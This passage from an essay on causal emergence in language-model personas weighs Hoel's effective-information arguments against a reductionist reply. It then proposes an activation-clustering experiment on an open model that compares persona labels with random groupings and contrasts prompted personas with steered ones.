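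Real conversations contain many clues of this sort. If a user writes "stop talking like a pirate", the coming change can be predicted from the context but not from the persona of the last reply. This counts as a failure of closure only if the researcher records the state after the user's message arrives, because before then neither level contains the request. A context may also contain the instruction "be a pirate until I mention my exam", which helps to predict later turns but not the next one. This is why the condition covers more than the next step.

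To estimate the gap, a researcher can train one predictor on the persona's history and another on the history together with the activations, then compare their errors on new conversations. The gap will look too small if the second predictor isn't good enough, and too large if the first isn't. A third predictor that receives shuffled activations would show how much of the difference comes from having more inputs.

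Even a closed persona may predict the model's behaviour poorly, because closure concerns only the persona's own future and leaves out other behaviour, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests. Li and colleagues compared prompted and steered versions of one persona in Llama. If the two methods are equally common, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether an answer to a harmful request will be unsafe, and knowing which method produced the persona removes about half of it.

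McKenzie describes causal closure as the ability to control a system at the macro level without knowing anything about the lower level. Someone who asked for "a conscientious persona" in that Llama model, without saying how to produce it, would not have controlled the model's safety. Splitting the label into "conscientious and refusing" and "conscientious and compliant" would improve the predictions, but each split makes the description of the persona more detailed.

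### The best case for a persona-level advantage

A defender of Hoel could appeal to ordinary explanation. In his blog post on the second theory, Hoel notes that people give almost all their causal explanations in terms of macroscales. If someone asks why a model wrote "Arr", "it was playing a pirate" is a satisfying answer. A list of the 4,000 tokens in its context would be a worse answer, because most of those tokens made no difference.

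A numerical example can illustrate this argument without making the effect any vaguer. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts, half of which produce a pirate persona. Those prompts lead to a reply in pirate dialect 95% of the time, and the others do so 1% of the time. The effect in every row below is "the reply is in pirate dialect".

| Cause | What the researcher changes | Sufficiency | Necessity | Sum minus 1 |
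|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact prompt | Picks any other prompt | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| The exact prompt | Alters one unimportant word | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| The pirate persona | Picks a prompt with another persona | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Replacing the persona nearly always makes a difference, but replacing the exact prompt often doesn't, because the new prompt may also produce a pirate. The second row uses the kind of local intervention that Comolatti and Hoel prefer, and in that row the exact wording has no causal strength.

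The defender could add that a persona isn't an arbitrary way to group contexts. Jansma and Hoel say a randomly chosen grouping is "often junk" because it averages over unrelated states. If the "pirate" and "tutor" groups score far higher than random groups of contexts, they correspond to something in the model.

Hoel's suggestion that nature may drive some systems at a macro level also offers an answer to the objection about intervention distributions, because people routinely drive language models at that level. A company that wants a tutor decides on the character first and treats the exact wording as a detail, so equal frequencies for personas may be more realistic than equal frequencies for token strings.

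Finally, the defender could reject the context as a baseline, because a record that keeps everything will always look like a perfect cause of its own next state, whether or not it explains anything. Hoel proposes applying his second theory to the many scales of deep neural networks and their concepts, and the natural baseline there would be features or activations rather than the complete text.

### The reductionist answer

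A reductionist can accept every number in the table and still object to the conclusion, because the persona's advantage over the exact prompt depends on which prompts the researcher lists. If only 100 of the 1,000 prompts produce a pirate, replacing a pirate prompt usually changes the dialect, so the exact prompt scores 0.85 instead of 0.47, even though the model responds to each prompt exactly as before.

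Low necessity means that other prompts would have had the same effect. The reductionist accepts this as a fact about prompts that anyone could state by listing the prompts that work. On this view, "pirate" is a short name for that list. The name is useful, and by Dewhurst's standard it could refer to a real pattern, but the model still receives only tokens.

Hoel replies to this kind of reduction by distinguishing a macro description from its score. He writes that even when macroscales are reducible, "their gains in causal primitives are by definition not." The reductionist disputes this definition because the gains disappear when both levels keep the same divisor and the same interventions.

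The two sides mainly disagree about whether unnecessary detail makes something a worse cause. If it does, the persona is a better answer than the prompt to why the model wrote "Arr". If it only makes something a worse explanation, the persona has no causal advantage. No experiment on a language model can settle this disagreement, but one could show whether the defender's factual claims are true.

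*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) sets a minimum standard that both sides could accept. Under this standard, any claim of emergence must rest on a coarse-graining that compresses the description of a system and still predicts its behaviour, but the change need not be sudden.

### An experiment on an open model

A researcher could run the test on one of the open models that Lu and colleagues used, such as Qwen 3 32B. The researcher chooses eight personas and collects several thousand conversations in which the model plays them, using many prompts for each persona and a fixed list of user messages on varied subjects. For every reply, the researcher averages a middle layer's activations over all the tokens. A clustering algorithm then sorts the replies into 64 groups with similar activations, and these groups are the microstates.

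A separate model judges which persona each reply shows, and each cluster takes the persona of most of its replies. The researcher publishes this assignment before measuring any transitions, because otherwise they could easily adjust the labels until the persona scored well.

To set the model to a cluster, the researcher picks a stored conversation at random from that cluster, adds a user message from the list and lets the model reply. The cluster nearest the new reply is the next microstate. Doing this 1,000 times for each cluster takes 64,000 replies. Smaller samples make mutual information look too high, especially when there are many states. With 100 replies per cluster, the error could reach 0.45 bits for the clusters but would be under 0.01 bits for the personas. With 1,000, it falls to about 0.04 bits for the clusters.

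The researcher then calculates EI and CP at both levels under four intervention distributions:

- all clusters equally often
- all personas equally often, with the clusters inside each persona equally likely
- the frequencies that occur in ordinary chats
- only the clusters closest to the present one.

The researcher can change the distribution by reweighting the rows of the matrix, without collecting new replies. Both levels get the same distribution each time. The researcher also calculates Hoel's original comparison, in which each level has its own uniform distribution, and reports it separately.

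The main control is 10,000 random groupings of the 64 clusters into eight groups of the same sizes as the personas. Any advantage that comes from group sizes alone will appear in these as well. But the personas could beat them easily if most random groupings are poor. A harder control groups the clusters by the subject of the conversation or the language of the reply, which, like personas, change slowly. A greedy search like Jansma and Hoel's, run on half the data and scored on the other half, would show how far the personas fall short of the best grouping it finds.

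The researcher repeats the measurements two replies ahead. If each of two personas lasts through one reply with probability 0.9, the model should be in the same persona after two replies with probability 0.82. In general, multiplying the one-reply persona matrix by itself should give the two-reply matrix. A mismatch would mean that the persona label leaves out something that affects which persona comes next.

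The last comparison tests whether the way of setting a persona matters. For each persona, the researcher produces one set of conversations by prompting and another by steering, and matches the two sets on how strongly the persona shows, as Li and colleagues did. Both sets then continue without steering, with the same user messages and some harmful requests.

| Test | Result in favour of the persona level | Result against it |
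|---|---|---|
| CP compared with the clusters | Higher under all four distributions | Higher under only one or two |
| CP compared with the controls | Higher than 99% of random groupings and than subject or language | No better than subject or language |
| Predicting the next persona | Activations help no more than shuffled activations | Activations clearly help |
| Two replies ahead | The multiplied matrix matches the measured one | The two matrices differ |
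| Prompting and steering | Similar next personas and refusal rates | Same label, different behaviour |

A higher EI that appears only in Hoel's original comparison would not support either side, because unequal group sizes can produce it. The researcher should also repeat the analysis with 32 and 128 clusters, and with activations from only the last token of each reply. If the persona beats the last token's activations but not the average over the whole reply, the last-token baseline was probably missing information.
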